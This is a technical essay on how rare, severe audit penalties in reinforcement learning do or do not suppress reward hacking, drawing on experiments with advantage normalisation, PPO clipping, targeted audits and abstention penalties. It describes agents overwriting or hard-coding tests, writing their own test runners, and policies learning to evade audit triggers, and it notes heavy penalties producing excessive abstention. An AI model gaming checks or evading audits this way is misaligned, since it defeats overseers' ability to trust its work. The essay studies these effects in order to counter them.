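So the required audit rate rises as exploits become rarer within a group, and successful training makes the remaining exploits harder to remove. Honest successes lower the required rate. If seven of the other 15 attempts solve the ticket honestly and eight fail, the lone exploit gains less from passing, and an audit rate of 21% is enough. If all 15 succeed honestly, an uncaught exploit has an advantage of zero, so any audit rate above zero makes its expected advantage negative. The cap therefore matters most on tasks that the policy can't yet do, where exploiting also gains the most.

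Becker's arithmetic holds exactly without the division. Li and colleagues show that the average update then depends on an audit scheme only through the audit probability multiplied by the change in a caught exploit's reward. With a gain of 1, a 1% audit rate and a penalty of 99, a caught exploit's reward falls from 1 to −99, so the product is 0.01 × −100 = −1. The average update is the same as if auditors had checked every output and given each exploit the reward of an honest failure.

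Dividing by the standard deviation causes a further problem in long trajectories. Suppose the 16 attempts are whole runs through the same 40 tickets and the penalty applies to the whole run, as in the earlier example where the caught run totalled −61 and the others about 40. All 20,000 tokens in the caught run get −3.75. Every token in the other 15 runs gets +0.25, including the tokens of about 30 uncaught exploits if 5% of outputs are exploits. Because the standard deviation is about 25, an uncaught run that solves two more tickets than another gets only 0.08 more per token. At a 1% audit rate, more than a quarter of these 16-run groups would contain a caught exploit, compared with fewer than one in a hundred if each ticket formed its own group.

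### Clipping

PPO limits the penalty's effect at a later stage. After collecting a batch of outputs, it makes several passes over the same data, and the policy moves away from the one that produced them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a limit on how much each sample can contribute to this movement. For each token, write r for its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the algorithm sampled it. PPO raises the smaller of two quantities,

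r × A and clip(r) × A,

where A is the advantage and clip(r) holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. The margin of 0.2 is the clip fraction, and developers can change it.

Suppose the advantage A is −100. At r = 1, the unclipped term rA and the clipped term both equal −100. As the token becomes less probable, both rise, reaching −80 at r = 0.8. Below that, the unclipped term keeps rising, to −70 at r = 0.7, but the clipped term stays at −80. PPO uses the smaller of the two, so the objective is flat and the penalty stops pushing the token's probability down. With an advantage of −1,000, the objective goes flat at −800, again at r = 0.8. The size of the penalty affects how quickly the token reaches that point and how much it influences the update relative to other samples on the way, but not where the point is. If r instead rises above 1.2, the unclipped term is the smaller one, and the penalty keeps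 pushing the probability back down.

If the policy chose a token with probability 0.99, one round of training on one penalised output stops pushing that probability down at about 0.79. Reaching 0.01 at that pace takes about 21 rounds, and each round needs a newly caught exploit. The limit is looser for a whole output. If ten tokens carry the decision to overwrite the tests and each loses 20% of its probability, the probability of the sequence falls by almost 90%. GSPO, a variant that Li, Tian and colleagues build on, instead clips a response's average token ratio (a geometric mean), so the push stops when that average has fallen by the clip fraction.

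The clip does not guarantee any of this. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping limits the objective's incentive, not the probability ratio itself. Other samples in the batch share the same parameters, so their gradients can move a token's ratio well past 0.8. Momentum, the part of an optimiser's step carried over from earlier gradients, can do the same. Wang, He and colleagues measured this on standard control benchmarks in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019). Ratios exceeded 4 on almost all the tasks, against an intended ceiling of 1.2. Depending on the task, the overall update was still pushing 25% to 45% of the samples already outside the range further out.

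Clipping also does nothing on the first step after sampling, because every ratio is then exactly 1, so an algorithm that makes only one update per batch never reaches the flat part of the objective. Li and colleagues used a clip fraction of 0.2, but their LeetCode runs made one update per batch, so dividing by the standard deviation, not clipping, limited the penalty.

They also used gradient clipping, another common safeguard, which applies to the batch as a whole. If the combined gradient is longer than a set limit, the algorithm scales all of it down to that length. Suppose a penalised output contributes a gradient of length 100, the rest of the batch contributes 1, and the limit is 1. After clipping, the penalised output contributes about 1 and everything else about 0.01. If the penalty were ten times heavier, the penalised output would still contribute about 1, but everything else would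 contribute about 0.001. Beyond a certain size, a heavier penalty adds no deterrence and reduces what the policy learns from the honest work in the same batch.

A developer who wants severity to matter could remove these safeguards, but results from Schulman and colleagues suggest caution. They tested their algorithm on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. It averaged 0.82 with a clip fraction of 0.2. Without clipping or any other limit, it averaged −0.39, below the random policy, because it failed badly on one task.

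### Equal expected fines, unequal results

Wang and colleagues tested Becker's trade with an algorithm that preserves the size of a penalty. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer general requests. The weaker check was a reward model built on the same base model, and the audit was a "gold" score averaged from two stronger reward models. Training ran for 600 steps, each with 64 requests and eight responses per request. The baseline for each response was the average reward of the other seven responses to the same request, and the algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation.

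An audited response received the gold score instead of the proxy score. If the proxy score exceeded the gold score by more than a tolerance, the response also received a penalty of F times the excess. The tolerance was set at the excess that only 10% of the untrained policy's responses reached. Wang and colleagues held p × F at 1, which closed 44% of the gap to full auditing in short pilot runs, and trained three runs at each of three settings. Because audits feed the gold score into training, it is no longer a neutral test, so their main outcome was how often two independent judge models preferred the trained policy's answer to that of the model before reinforcement learning.

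| Audits | Fine multiplier F | Judges' preference rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| 100%, no fine | 0 | 0.757 | −0.26 |

The preference rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. If only the expected fine mattered, the preference rate would have stayed flat. Most of the rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and the difference in preference rate between 5% and 20% was smaller than the spread among the 5% runs.

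The capture index is the share of the gain on the routine check that the gold score does not confirm. Rare, severe audits halved the index but barely changed the judges' gold score, which ended at 1.72 with audits and 1.67 without. Most of the improvement in the index therefore came from a smaller gain on the routine check. The penalties seem to have discouraged the policy from inflating its score, but not to have taught it to write better answers.

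Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise. Without normalisation, the most negative advantage in training was −1.3 with no audits, −7.5 at a 20% audit rate and −28.7 at 2%. A few fined responses dominated each update in which they appeared.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because a higher audit rate also replaces the proxy score with the gold score more often. When they ran audits at 5% without a fine, the preference rate was 0.680, compared with 0.709 with the fine. That suggests the fine accounted for most of the effect at 5%, but they did not run the same check at 20%, where the extra gold signal is four times as large. Their reward also inflates nearly every response to some degree, for instance for heavy formatting or invented details. The result might differ for a sharply defined act such as overwriting a test file.

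They also tried targeting the audits, checking a response when the policy's own reward model scored it far higher than a second reward model from another family did. This rule reached 0.731, the best result among the partial audits, but it audited 8.2% of responses instead of the planned 5%, and there was a faint sign that the policy was staying just below the threshold. Random and targeted checks raised the preference rate about equally per thousand audits.

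### Which outputs to audit and what reward to give them

Li and colleagues aimed their audits and got a very different result. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on LeetCode puzzles, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step, and a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown-Code, with eight attempts at each of 32 problems. Each run lasted 40 steps. In LeetCode, an attempt earned 3.5 for passing the basic check and 0.5 for failing it but using the proper format. In Countdown-Code, the rewards were 1.2 and 0.2.

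They first varied the reward for a caught exploit. The obvious choice is the reward of an honest failure, which is 0.5 in LeetCode. Suppose a LeetCode group contains four exploits and twelve failures, and auditors catch all four exploits. Every attempt then receives 0.5, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The alternative is a *reflected penalty*, which lies as far below a failure's reward as a pass lies above it. This penalty is −2.5 in LeetCode and −0.8 in Countdown-Code. In the example group, it changes each exploit's advantage from +1.68 if uncaught to −1.68, and each failure's from −0.56 to +0.56.

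When auditors check a whole group like this one, dividing by the standard deviation means that any reward lower than a failure's has the same effect. A LeetCode run with a penalty of only −0.25 also suppressed exploits.

The other choice is which groups to audit. In a group of 16, an uncaught exploit has an advantage of +3.75 if it is the only pass, +1.68 if four attempts pass and +0.25 if fifteen do. Li and colleagues therefore audited whole groups in order of how many attempts had passed, fewest first, until they had checked the planned share of all passes. The table shows exploits as a share of all outputs in the last ten steps of the LeetCode runs. Ranges cover repeated runs.

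| Outputs audited | Share of passes audited | Reward of a caught exploit | Exploits at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 53% |
| Random single outputs | 33% | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| Random whole groups | 33% | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| Groups with fewest passes first | 33% | −2.5 | 0–0.2% |
| Groups with fewest passes first | 20% | −2.5 | 0.1–0.3% |
| Groups with fewest passes first | 10% | −2.5 | 40–45% |
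| All passes | 100% | 0.5 | 1–21% |
| All passes | 100% | −2.5 | 0% |

Auditing every pass and treating exploits as ordinary failures did worse than auditing a fifth of the passes, starting with the groups that had the fewest, and penalizing exploits more heavily than failures. The order of the groups mattered as much as the penalty. Random audits left exploits nearly as common as no audits did, while starting with the groups that had the fewest passes removed them within about ten steps and used roughly half as many audits. Part of the saving came from catching exploits more often. Over the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the audits in those groups caught an exploit, against 44% to 46% for random groups. The rest came from the audit budget, which was a share of passing outputs and so fell as exploits disappeared.

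Targeted auditing and the reflected penalty worked only in combination. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step and gave caught exploits the same reward as failures, the exploit rate ended at 46%, no better than with eight random groups. With the same audits and the reflected penalty, it ended at 0.04%.

On new LeetCode problems, policies trained with random group audits exploited in 49% to 62% of responses, up from 15% at the start of training, while policies trained with targeted audits did so in at most 0.3%. The random-audit policies also wrote their own `run_tests` function, the habit underlying the exploit, in 84% to 95% of training responses, including most of the correct ones. In Countdown-Code, a single run with random groups ended with a 50% exploit rate, compared with 0.08% for targeted groups, and the random-group run solved 5.3 percentage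 points fewer new problems.

Random audits failed, as expected from Becker's account. With a third of passes audited, the penalty has to exceed twice the gain, but the reflected penalty only equals the gain, so an exploit still produced a net gain on average. Those runs therefore do not test whether a heavier penalty could have made random audits work. Two other sets of runs come closer to testing this.

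In the first, auditors checked each LeetCode output with probability 40%, and a caught exploit received −11.5. This penalty was four times the gain, well above the threshold of 1.5 times. Checking whole groups at random failed in both runs. Checking single outputs at random gave late exploit rates 39 and 32 percentage points lower than checking whole groups. It suppressed exploits in one run and left a rate of 13.7% in the other. The difference fits the first table in this section, where one heavily penalised output weakens the reinforcement of uncaught exploits in the same group. Checking single outputs puts a penalised output in more groups, so the severe penalty helped by weakening that reinforcement rather than by discouraging the caught exploit more.

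In the second, Li and colleagues tried to compensate for a 10% budget with the same penalty of −11.5, still starting with the groups that had the fewest passes. Exploits fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20 but climbed back to 10.2% by the last five steps. When training continued with a fresh optimiser, they reached 44.9% within ten steps, so by step 50 the policy was about as bad as ever.

A worked example suggests why the heavier penalty had so little extra effect. In a group with four caught exploits, four correct answers and eight failures, moving the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5 changes each exploit's advantage from −1.37 to −1.64, and no penalty could push it below −1.68. The advantage of each correct answer drops from +1.37 to +0.88. But when Li and colleagues left the penalty at −2.5 and multiplied the audited groups' change in advantage by 3.1 *after* the division, exploits fell to 0.04%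 with a 10% budget, in a single run.

Before training, they also computed the summed advantage of the exploits on about 1,000 prompts, the quantity behind the audit-rate table above. Its sign correctly predicted whether exploits would vanish or persist in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions they had recorded in advance. The prediction failed for the continuation of the −11.5 run, which is not included in this count. The size of the sum predicted results poorly. An audit rule designed to make the sum more negative trained worse than the simple ordering.

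### The cost of making rare audits count in full

A standard statistical remedy for partial audits is to divide each correction by the audit probability, so that the average correction equals that of a full audit. At a 28% audit rate in Countdown-Code, this gives a caught exploit a reward of 1.2 − 2.0/0.28, or about −5.9. As in Becker's reasoning, the penalty is inversely proportional to the audit rate.

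Li and colleagues ran this scheme with and without the division by the standard deviation, keeping the task, penalty and audit rate the same. With the division, exploits fell only from a quarter to 19%. Without it, they ended at 0.8%. Each figure comes from one run, but two more runs without the division also ended below 1%. This comparison is the most direct evidence available that normalisation can cancel the effect of a penalty's size in real training.

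Removing the division solved the exploit problem but lowered accuracy on new problems. Across three pairs of runs, the policies trained with the scaled penalty scored 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than those trained with targeted audits and a fixed penalty of −0.8. Some of the loss came from answers that hit the length limit, but the gap was still 4.5 to 5.9 points among finished answers.

A second scheme kept the division and scaled the advantages afterwards. For each audited group, it computed how much a full audit would change the normalised advantages and divided that change by the audit probability. This also reduced exploits, to between 0.4% and 2.2%, and again lowered accuracy on new Countdown-Code problems, by 8.0 to 11.5 points. In LeetCode the scheme caused no detectable loss, but the test had little power because accuracy there hardly changed even when most outputs were exploits.

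Both schemes estimate the update that a full audit would produce. To test whether that update itself reduced accuracy, Li and colleagues trained with actual full audits, and accuracy stayed within about two points of the targeted policies. So the loss came from the randomness of the estimate. When they used the second scheme but audited groups more often if they had few passes, they recovered most of the lost accuracy in the one run they tried. They could not tell which part of the randomness causes the loss.

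Targeted audits with a fixed penalty are steady but biased, since they ignore many exploits altogether. In Countdown-Code, targeted audits without the division also removed exploits and gave more correct answers late in training, by 4.5 to 11.1 points, though responses grew longer. The problem with the scaled penalty was therefore that it was both rare and large, which fits what Wang and colleagues found at a 2% audit rate.

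Some alternatives failed. Li and colleagues adapted a method from Moya and colleagues that keeps the proxy reward and adds a separate correction designed not to interfere with it, but exploits rose to 65%. Training only on the audited groups removed exploits, but the policy's responses grew longer, and a third of its responses to new problems contained no answer.

### Probability against severity

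Taken at face value, Becker's inequality implies that a developer can cut the audit rate from 10% to 1% by raising the penalty from 9 to 99. With normalised advantages, the increase makes almost no difference, because the algorithm already discards most of a penalty of 9. Without normalisation, the rarer, larger penalty has the same average effect on the policy update but makes the updates noisier. Both Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that noisier training produced worse policies, even where the exploits went away.

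Estimating the harm at a 1% audit rate requires extrapolation. Under the second scaling scheme, the variance that auditing adds to each advantage is proportional to (1 − q)/q, where q is the chance that auditors check a group. This factor is 2.6 at 28%, the rate at which Countdown-Code lost around ten points of accuracy. At 1% it is 99, nearly 40 times as large. A larger batch would average out some of the noise, but matching the 28% runs would take roughly 40 times as many groups per update. The developer would then audit somewhat more groups than at 28%, so the lower rate would no longer reduce the amount of auditing.

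The experiments are small, and some of their features probably make audits look more effective than they would be for a long-running agent. The models had between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and every task was a single response of at most 2,048 tokens, far shorter than an agent's 40 tickets. Li and colleagues trained for only 40 steps, starting from models that already exploited, so they could not see whether exploits return later, as they did under the −11.5 penalty. Their audit was a test suite that they treated as always right, and it took little enough compute that they could run it on everything to measure the results. Wang and colleagues used a pair of reward models, which can also be fooled. If an audit consistently missed one kind of exploit, training would push the policy towards that kind.

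Targeting also requires several attempts at the same task, which the developer may not have. Sorting groups by the number of passes works because an exploit that passes when the other attempts in its group fail is both well rewarded and suspicious. On a real project, the agent might attempt each ticket only once, leaving nothing to compare. Auditors could look for other signs of trouble, such as a change to a test file, but the policy could learn to avoid whatever signs raise the audit rate.

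## Where does the probability go when an output is pushed down?

A penalty marks text that the policy should not have produced but gives no example of what it should have produced instead. When an audit catches the coding agent overwriting the tests on ticket 17, the update lowers the probability of that text and raises the total probability of all other texts by the same amount. The texts that gain might be honest repairs, admissions of failure or other ways of cheating, depending on what the policy already tended to write and what else is in the batch.

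### How the alternatives divide the lost probability

A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. A candidate i with score z_i gets

π_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j),

where the sum runs over all candidates. If the score of one candidate, a, changes and the other scores stay fixed, the probabilities change at these rates:

∂π_a/∂z_a = π_a(1 − π_a),

∂π_j/∂z_a = −π_a π_j for every other candidate j.

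Lowering a's score by a small amount ε adds ε × π_a × π_j to the probability of each alternative j, so an alternative that was three times as likely as another gains three times as much. Large changes also divide the probability in proportion to how likely the alternatives were, because the ratio between two alternatives' probabilities depends only on their own scores.

Suppose a stuck agent has three options, each treated as a single choice with one score. It overwrites the tests (exploit A) with probability 0.5, writes code that returns the values the tests expect (exploit B) with probability 0.3, and works honestly with probability 0.2. An audit catches exploit A.

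| | Before | A's score lowered by 2 | A removed entirely | Gradient step on all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Exploit B | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Honest work | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| All exploits | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Lowering A's score by 2 cuts A to about 12% of outputs, but B grows from 30% to 53%, so exploits still make up 65%. A larger penalty on A can't bring that total below 60%, because B and honest work keep their ratio of three to two.

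The last column is closer to what training does. The gradient of log π_a is 1 − π_a for a's own score and −π_j for each other score, so a negative advantage lowers A's score and raises the others, each in proportion to its probability. A step that lowers A's score by 2 raises B's by 1.2 and honest work's by only 0.8. B gains on honest work even though the audit gave no information about either. B also keeps earning a reward of 1 whenever it passes the check and is not audited.

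The side effects are worse when the penalised output was already unlikely. Suppose the agent overwrites the tests with probability 0.90, admits failure with probability 0.08 and returns hard-coded values with probability 0.02, and an auditor catches the hard-coded values. One gradient step, with the learning rate times the advantage equal to −1, changes these probabilities to 0.96, 0.04 and 0.003. Admitting failure loses more probability than returning hard-coded values does, and all the lost probability goes to overwriting the tests.

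Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the name "squeezing effect" for the movement of probability from outputs that are pushed down to those the model already finds most likely. They proved the effect for simple softmax models, then looked for it in language models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and pushes the preferred one up and the rejected one down. The probability of nearly every response they tracked fell during training, including the preferred ones. The lost probability went to the text that the model already found most likely at each step, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. That text need not be a good answer, and they suggest that the effect may explain why such models start to repeat phrases.

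Ren and Sutherland's set-up limits what their results imply for audits. The rejected responses came from a fixed dataset, so many were unlikely under the model. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the text that auditors penalise, so that text was usually fairly likely to begin with. Ren and Sutherland offer this difference as one reason why training on a model's own samples tends to work better. They also weakened the effect by first training the model to produce the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones. After DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred the resulting answers in 65% to 69% of comparisons, and Claude in 52% to 60%.

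Later work has mostly tried to restrain the negative push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studied models that read both images and text, and traced the squeezing effect to oversized gradients from rejected responses that the model already recognized as bad. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reported a much milder effect after softening the push on the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extended the analysis to group-relative training, where the strength of the push varies from token to token, and defined a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update. These remedies don't transfer easily to rare, heavy penalties, because a developer who relies on such penalties wants a strong push.

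The three-option example also simplifies by giving each option an independent score. A real network computes all its scores from shared parameters, so an update aimed at one response also moves others that the network treats as similar. Ren and Sutherland found that rephrasings of a rejected response became less likely along with it, though more slowly. If the network treats hard-coding the expected values as similar to overwriting the tests, B will fall along with A or at least gain less. If it treats them as unrelated, the table is roughly right.

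### Group training learns only from differences

Group-relative training depends even more on what else the policy produces, because it compares attempts at the same task. Suppose all eight attempts at ticket 17 overwrite the tests and an audit catches one of them. The eight advantages add up to zero and normalisation discards the size of a heavy penalty, so the caught attempt gets an advantage of about −2.47 and each of the other seven gets about +0.35.

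Write the direction that makes attempt i more probable as s + d_i. Here s is the part that all eight attempts share, the overwriting of the tests, and d_i is whatever is peculiar to attempt i. The update is then

Σ A_i (s + d_i) = s × Σ A_i + Σ A_i d_i = Σ A_i d_i.

The part the attempts share cancels, so the update contains no net push against the exploit the audit found. It pushes only against the peculiarities of the caught attempt. If that attempt was the only one with a terse report, terse reports get −2.47 and longer reports get +2.47 in total, so the policy still overwrites tests but learns to write longer reports.

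Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would not help, because subtracting the group's average is enough to make the advantages sum to zero. The baseline that Wang and colleagues used in their audit experiments, the average of the other responses, also makes them sum to zero. Auditing all eight attempts would not help either, because eight equal penalties make every advantage zero. The algorithm needs an expected reward from outside the group. If earlier training had set that expectation at 1, a caught attempt with a reward of −100 would get an advantage of −101, the other attempts would get 0, and the shared exploit would receive the full downward push.

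The group can instead include honest attempts. In the next table, all eight attempts again pass the quick check, and one exploit is caught and heavily penalized.

| Honest successes among the eight | Net push on exploits | Net push on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to push |
| 1 | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| 4 | −1.41 | +1.41 |
| 7 | −2.47 | +2.47 |

With four honest successes, the three uncaught exploits get +0.35 each and the caught one gets −2.47, so the exploits total −1.41 and the honest attempts total +1.41. The honest attempts give the policy an example of what to do instead, which the penalty alone does not. They are rarest on tasks the policy cannot yet do and in policies that already exploit almost everywhere.

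That second condition can develop during training. Li and colleagues studied LeetCode runs in which a caught exploit received the same reward as an honest failure. As exploiting spread, the share of exploits that fell in groups where at least 12 of 16 attempts passed rose from about half to more than 80%. They also found that when auditors checked only part of a group, chance decided which of several similar exploits received the penalty, which added a lot of noise to individual updates.

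Moya and colleagues divide outputs into correct ones, exploits and those that the check rejects. The three probabilities sum to one, so when exploits become less likely, their probability can go to rejected outputs instead of correct ones. Moya and colleagues therefore want a correction to lower the probability of exploits without lowering that of correct outputs. They also warn against tracking exploits as a share of accepted outputs, because that share can fall while exploits become more common. If correct outputs rise from 10% to 40% and exploits rise from 20% to 30%, the exploits' share falls from 67% to 43%.

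Rewarding correct work can also make exploits more likely. Moya and colleagues show that the update direction that favours correct outputs over rejected ones may also favour exploits over correct outputs, an effect they call leakage. For example, an agent rewarded for honest patches that pass the tests might get better at passing the tests by any means. Their correction uses audits that confirm correct outputs as well as audits that expose wrong ones. It reduced exploits and raised correctness in their experiments, but failed when Li and colleagues adapted it.

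### Negative examples on their own

Unlearning means making a trained model forget particular text, such as private information. Research on it shows what happens when a model gets only negative examples, because the simplest method, gradient ascent, lowers the probability of that text step by step without supplying anything to replace it.

*ReLearn* (February 2025) describes two stages. When a model has several likely continuations, the negative updates first suppress the top one, and the second most likely, which may be just as sensitive, takes its place. If the updates continue, they suppress the other likely tokens too, and the probability spreads over random ones. When a single continuation dominates, the probability goes straight to random tokens.

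*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows both outcomes in a model with one billion parameters. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always". Negative preference optimization, which weakens the push once the text has become unlikely, kept the model fluent. It cut the probability of the target sentence that an author typically writes in English from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then answered that she mainly writes in English. This still scored as substantial forgetting on the usual automatic metrics.

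One remedy is to lower the probability of both the target and the model's most confident alternatives, either token by token or as whole sampled responses. On three unlearning benchmarks, this gave a better balance between forgetting and keeping useful abilities than earlier methods. The equivalent for an audited exploit would be to sample the policy's new outputs on the same ticket, audit them, and penalise any further exploits. This requires more audits, but directs them at outputs that have just gained probability.

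A rare penalty is much less likely than unlearning to reduce a policy to gibberish, because unlearning repeats negative updates on the same fixed text, while a rare penalty applies once to a fresh sample in a batch that also includes rewards for other work. The more relevant unlearning result is the shift of probability to a paraphrase, because a policy that exploits in several ways can similarly shift probability from the penalized exploit to a different one.

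Studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check scores each answer, are closer to the audit setting. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that learning from wrong answers alone could widen the range of problems a model solves. That December, Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, training each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on correct answers only, on wrong answers only, and on both. Wrong answers kept the policy more varied and made its responses longer. The earlier claim held up only partly and on one model, where training on wrong answers alone matched ordinary training when the model had 32 attempts at each problem.

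Another of Tang and colleagues' models did not improve steadily when it learned only from negative samples, and its output eventually turned into garbled characters. They attribute this to updates that keep moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones become common. When the same model learned only from positive samples, it began to guess answers without working through the problem, which is itself an exploit.

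They also varied the relative weights of positive and negative samples when training on both. Weighting negative samples twice as heavily as positive ones worked best, while much heavier negative weights made the model overly cautious and slowed its learning. Penalising high-probability tokens made the model's output more varied, and penalising low-probability tokens made it less varied. That fits the squeezing effect, in which penalising an unlikely option mostly raises the probability of the most likely one.

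### Withdrawal from the task

On almost any task, one alternative to exploiting is to give up. An agent that can't repair the fault on ticket 17 should admit it, so some of the lost probability ought to go there. It becomes a fault when the agent also gives up on tickets it could have done. (It may also learn to refuse whenever certain words appear, which is a separate problem.)

Experiments on answering questions measure this trade most clearly, because they give different rewards to a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention such as "I don't know". Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, used 1, −λ and 0 respectively. If the model's answer is right with probability c, answering earns c − λ(1 − c) on average. This beats the 0 for abstaining when

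c > λ/(1 + λ).

With a penalty of λ = 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 91% with λ = 10 and 95% with λ = 20. A model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on logic puzzles using a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty affected the update. Without a penalty, the model answered almost everything and got about 15% wrong. With λ = 1, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

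With λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training. By step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them, but still on more than 95% of the hard ones. With λ = 20, it abstained on everything. Maximizing reward doesn't require this, since the λ = 10 model could evidently solve most easy puzzles. But a model that always abstains can't recover, because it produces no correct answers for training to reinforce.

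In the same paper, a penalty in training changed behaviour, but stating the same penalty in the instructions had almost no effect. Mohamadi and colleagues gave eleven leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the option to abstain and warned them that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, yet the models almost never abstained.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used group-relative training with a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers. The table shows the share of each kind of response before and after that training, except in the last row, which compares Mohamadi and colleagues' training without a penalty and with λ = 10 on competition mathematics problems.

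| Experiment | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: Llama 8B with documents to consult | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% | 7.7% → 24.0% |
| Gao and colleagues: Llama 8B on factual questions | 38.7% → 34.9% | 55.3% → 11.5% | 6.0% → 53.6% |
| Gao and colleagues: Qwen 7B on factual questions | 23.0% → 11.9% | 44.5% → 5.1% | 32.5% → 83.0% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues: Qwen 4B on mathematics | 89% → 63% | 11.4% → 2.8% | near 0 → 34.4% |

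Wrong answers fell sharply in every case, but the number of correct answers lost varied. In the mathematics experiment, the model lost about three correct answers for each wrong answer it avoided. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer is really ten times as bad as a correct one is good, but not if the developer chose a penalty of 10 only to make it large enough to change the policy's behavior. With λ = 1, wrong answers still fell to 6.3%, and 87.6% of the model's answers were correct.

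The Qwen result on factual questions is harder to defend, because half of the correct answers disappeared under a penalty of only 1. Gao and colleagues trace this to the composition of the groups. In a group of only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions are the best responses, so they always get a positive advantage. If the group also contains a correct answer, they can get a negative advantage. Groups without a correct answer are far more common early in training, so the policy moves towards abstaining before it has had much practice at answering. In their runs with the smallest batches, it soon abstained on every question. All rewards in a group were then equal, so learning stopped. For the same reason, a policy learns nothing about exploiting from a group made up entirely of exploits.

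Wei and colleagues found the same two kinds of group but a smaller loss. On the same factual questions, with the same Qwen model and no documents to consult, correct answers fell only from 27.7% to 23.5%, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the details of training. Abstention can also rise without any negative reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. The trained model abstained on 55% of the questions in one factual test and 28% in a harder scientific one, with a relative loss of accuracy below 15%.

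Gao and colleagues reduced the loss by making the reward for abstaining depend on the group. If at least one attempt in the group was correct, an abstention got −1, the same as a wrong answer, and otherwise it got 1. They also added a first stage in which half the training data carried no penalty for wrong answers. The Llama model then ended with 42.7% correct, 16.7% wrong and 40.6% abstaining, which was more correct and fewer wrong answers than before training. When they removed the penalty from all the data in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never relearned to in the second stage, because it no longer produced any abstentions for training to reward. It might be equally hard to use penalties to teach an agent to admit failure if it never does so already.

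All these experiments checked every answer. With rare audits, the same threshold applies to the average reward. Suppose the agent makes an honest attempt that passes the initial check but may still be wrong, and auditors penalise any wrong patch that earned a reward. A wrong patch then earns 1 − p(1 + F) on average, where p is the audit rate and F is the penalty, while admitting failure earns 0. This makes λ equal to p(1 + F) − 1.

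| Penalty F at a 1% audit rate | Equivalent λ | Confidence needed to submit a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 999 | 9 | 90% |
| 2,099 | 20 | 95% |

A developer who sets the penalty at ten times Becker's threshold, to be safe, also trains the agent to give up on any ticket where it is less than 90% likely to be right, provided the training algorithm preserves the penalty's size. The agent loses this incentive to give up if auditors score an honest mistake 0, the same as an admitted failure, and reserve the penalty for deliberate gaming. But auditors would then have to tell honest mistakes from gaming, and a wrong patch that happens to pass the tests can look much the same whether the agent misunderstood the fault or tuned its code to the tests.

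## Which features of the penalised output does the model learn to avoid?

The penalty for ticket 17 does not mark the overwritten tests as the offence. The penalised text is also in Rust, concerns payments, ends with a terse report, and has many other properties nobody noticed, such as its length or the order in which the agent opened the files.

### How many explanations survive a few penalties

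Suppose there are 50 incidental features, each unrelated to exploiting and occurring independently in half of all outputs. A feature can explain every penalty so far only if every penalised output had it. After n penalties, each feature meets this condition with probability (1/2)^n, so on average 50/2^n of them do.

| Penalised outputs | Shared features, out of 50 | Shared features, out of 5,000 |
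|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 156 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 0.002 | 0.15 |

Each penalty halves the list of candidate features. With 50 features, ten penalties usually leave the exploit as the only candidate, and with 5,000 features, only about seven more are needed. Even rare audits can supply that many, since they caught about 50 exploits in the earlier run of 100,000 outputs.

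Real features are harder to rule out. If each of the 50 occurred in 90% of outputs, about 17 would still be present in all ten penalised outputs. Some features are also correlated with exploits. An agent mostly cheats when it is stuck, so caught exploits tend to follow long attempts on hard tickets, and further penalties strengthen that association. Rewarding honest work on hard tickets would weaken it.

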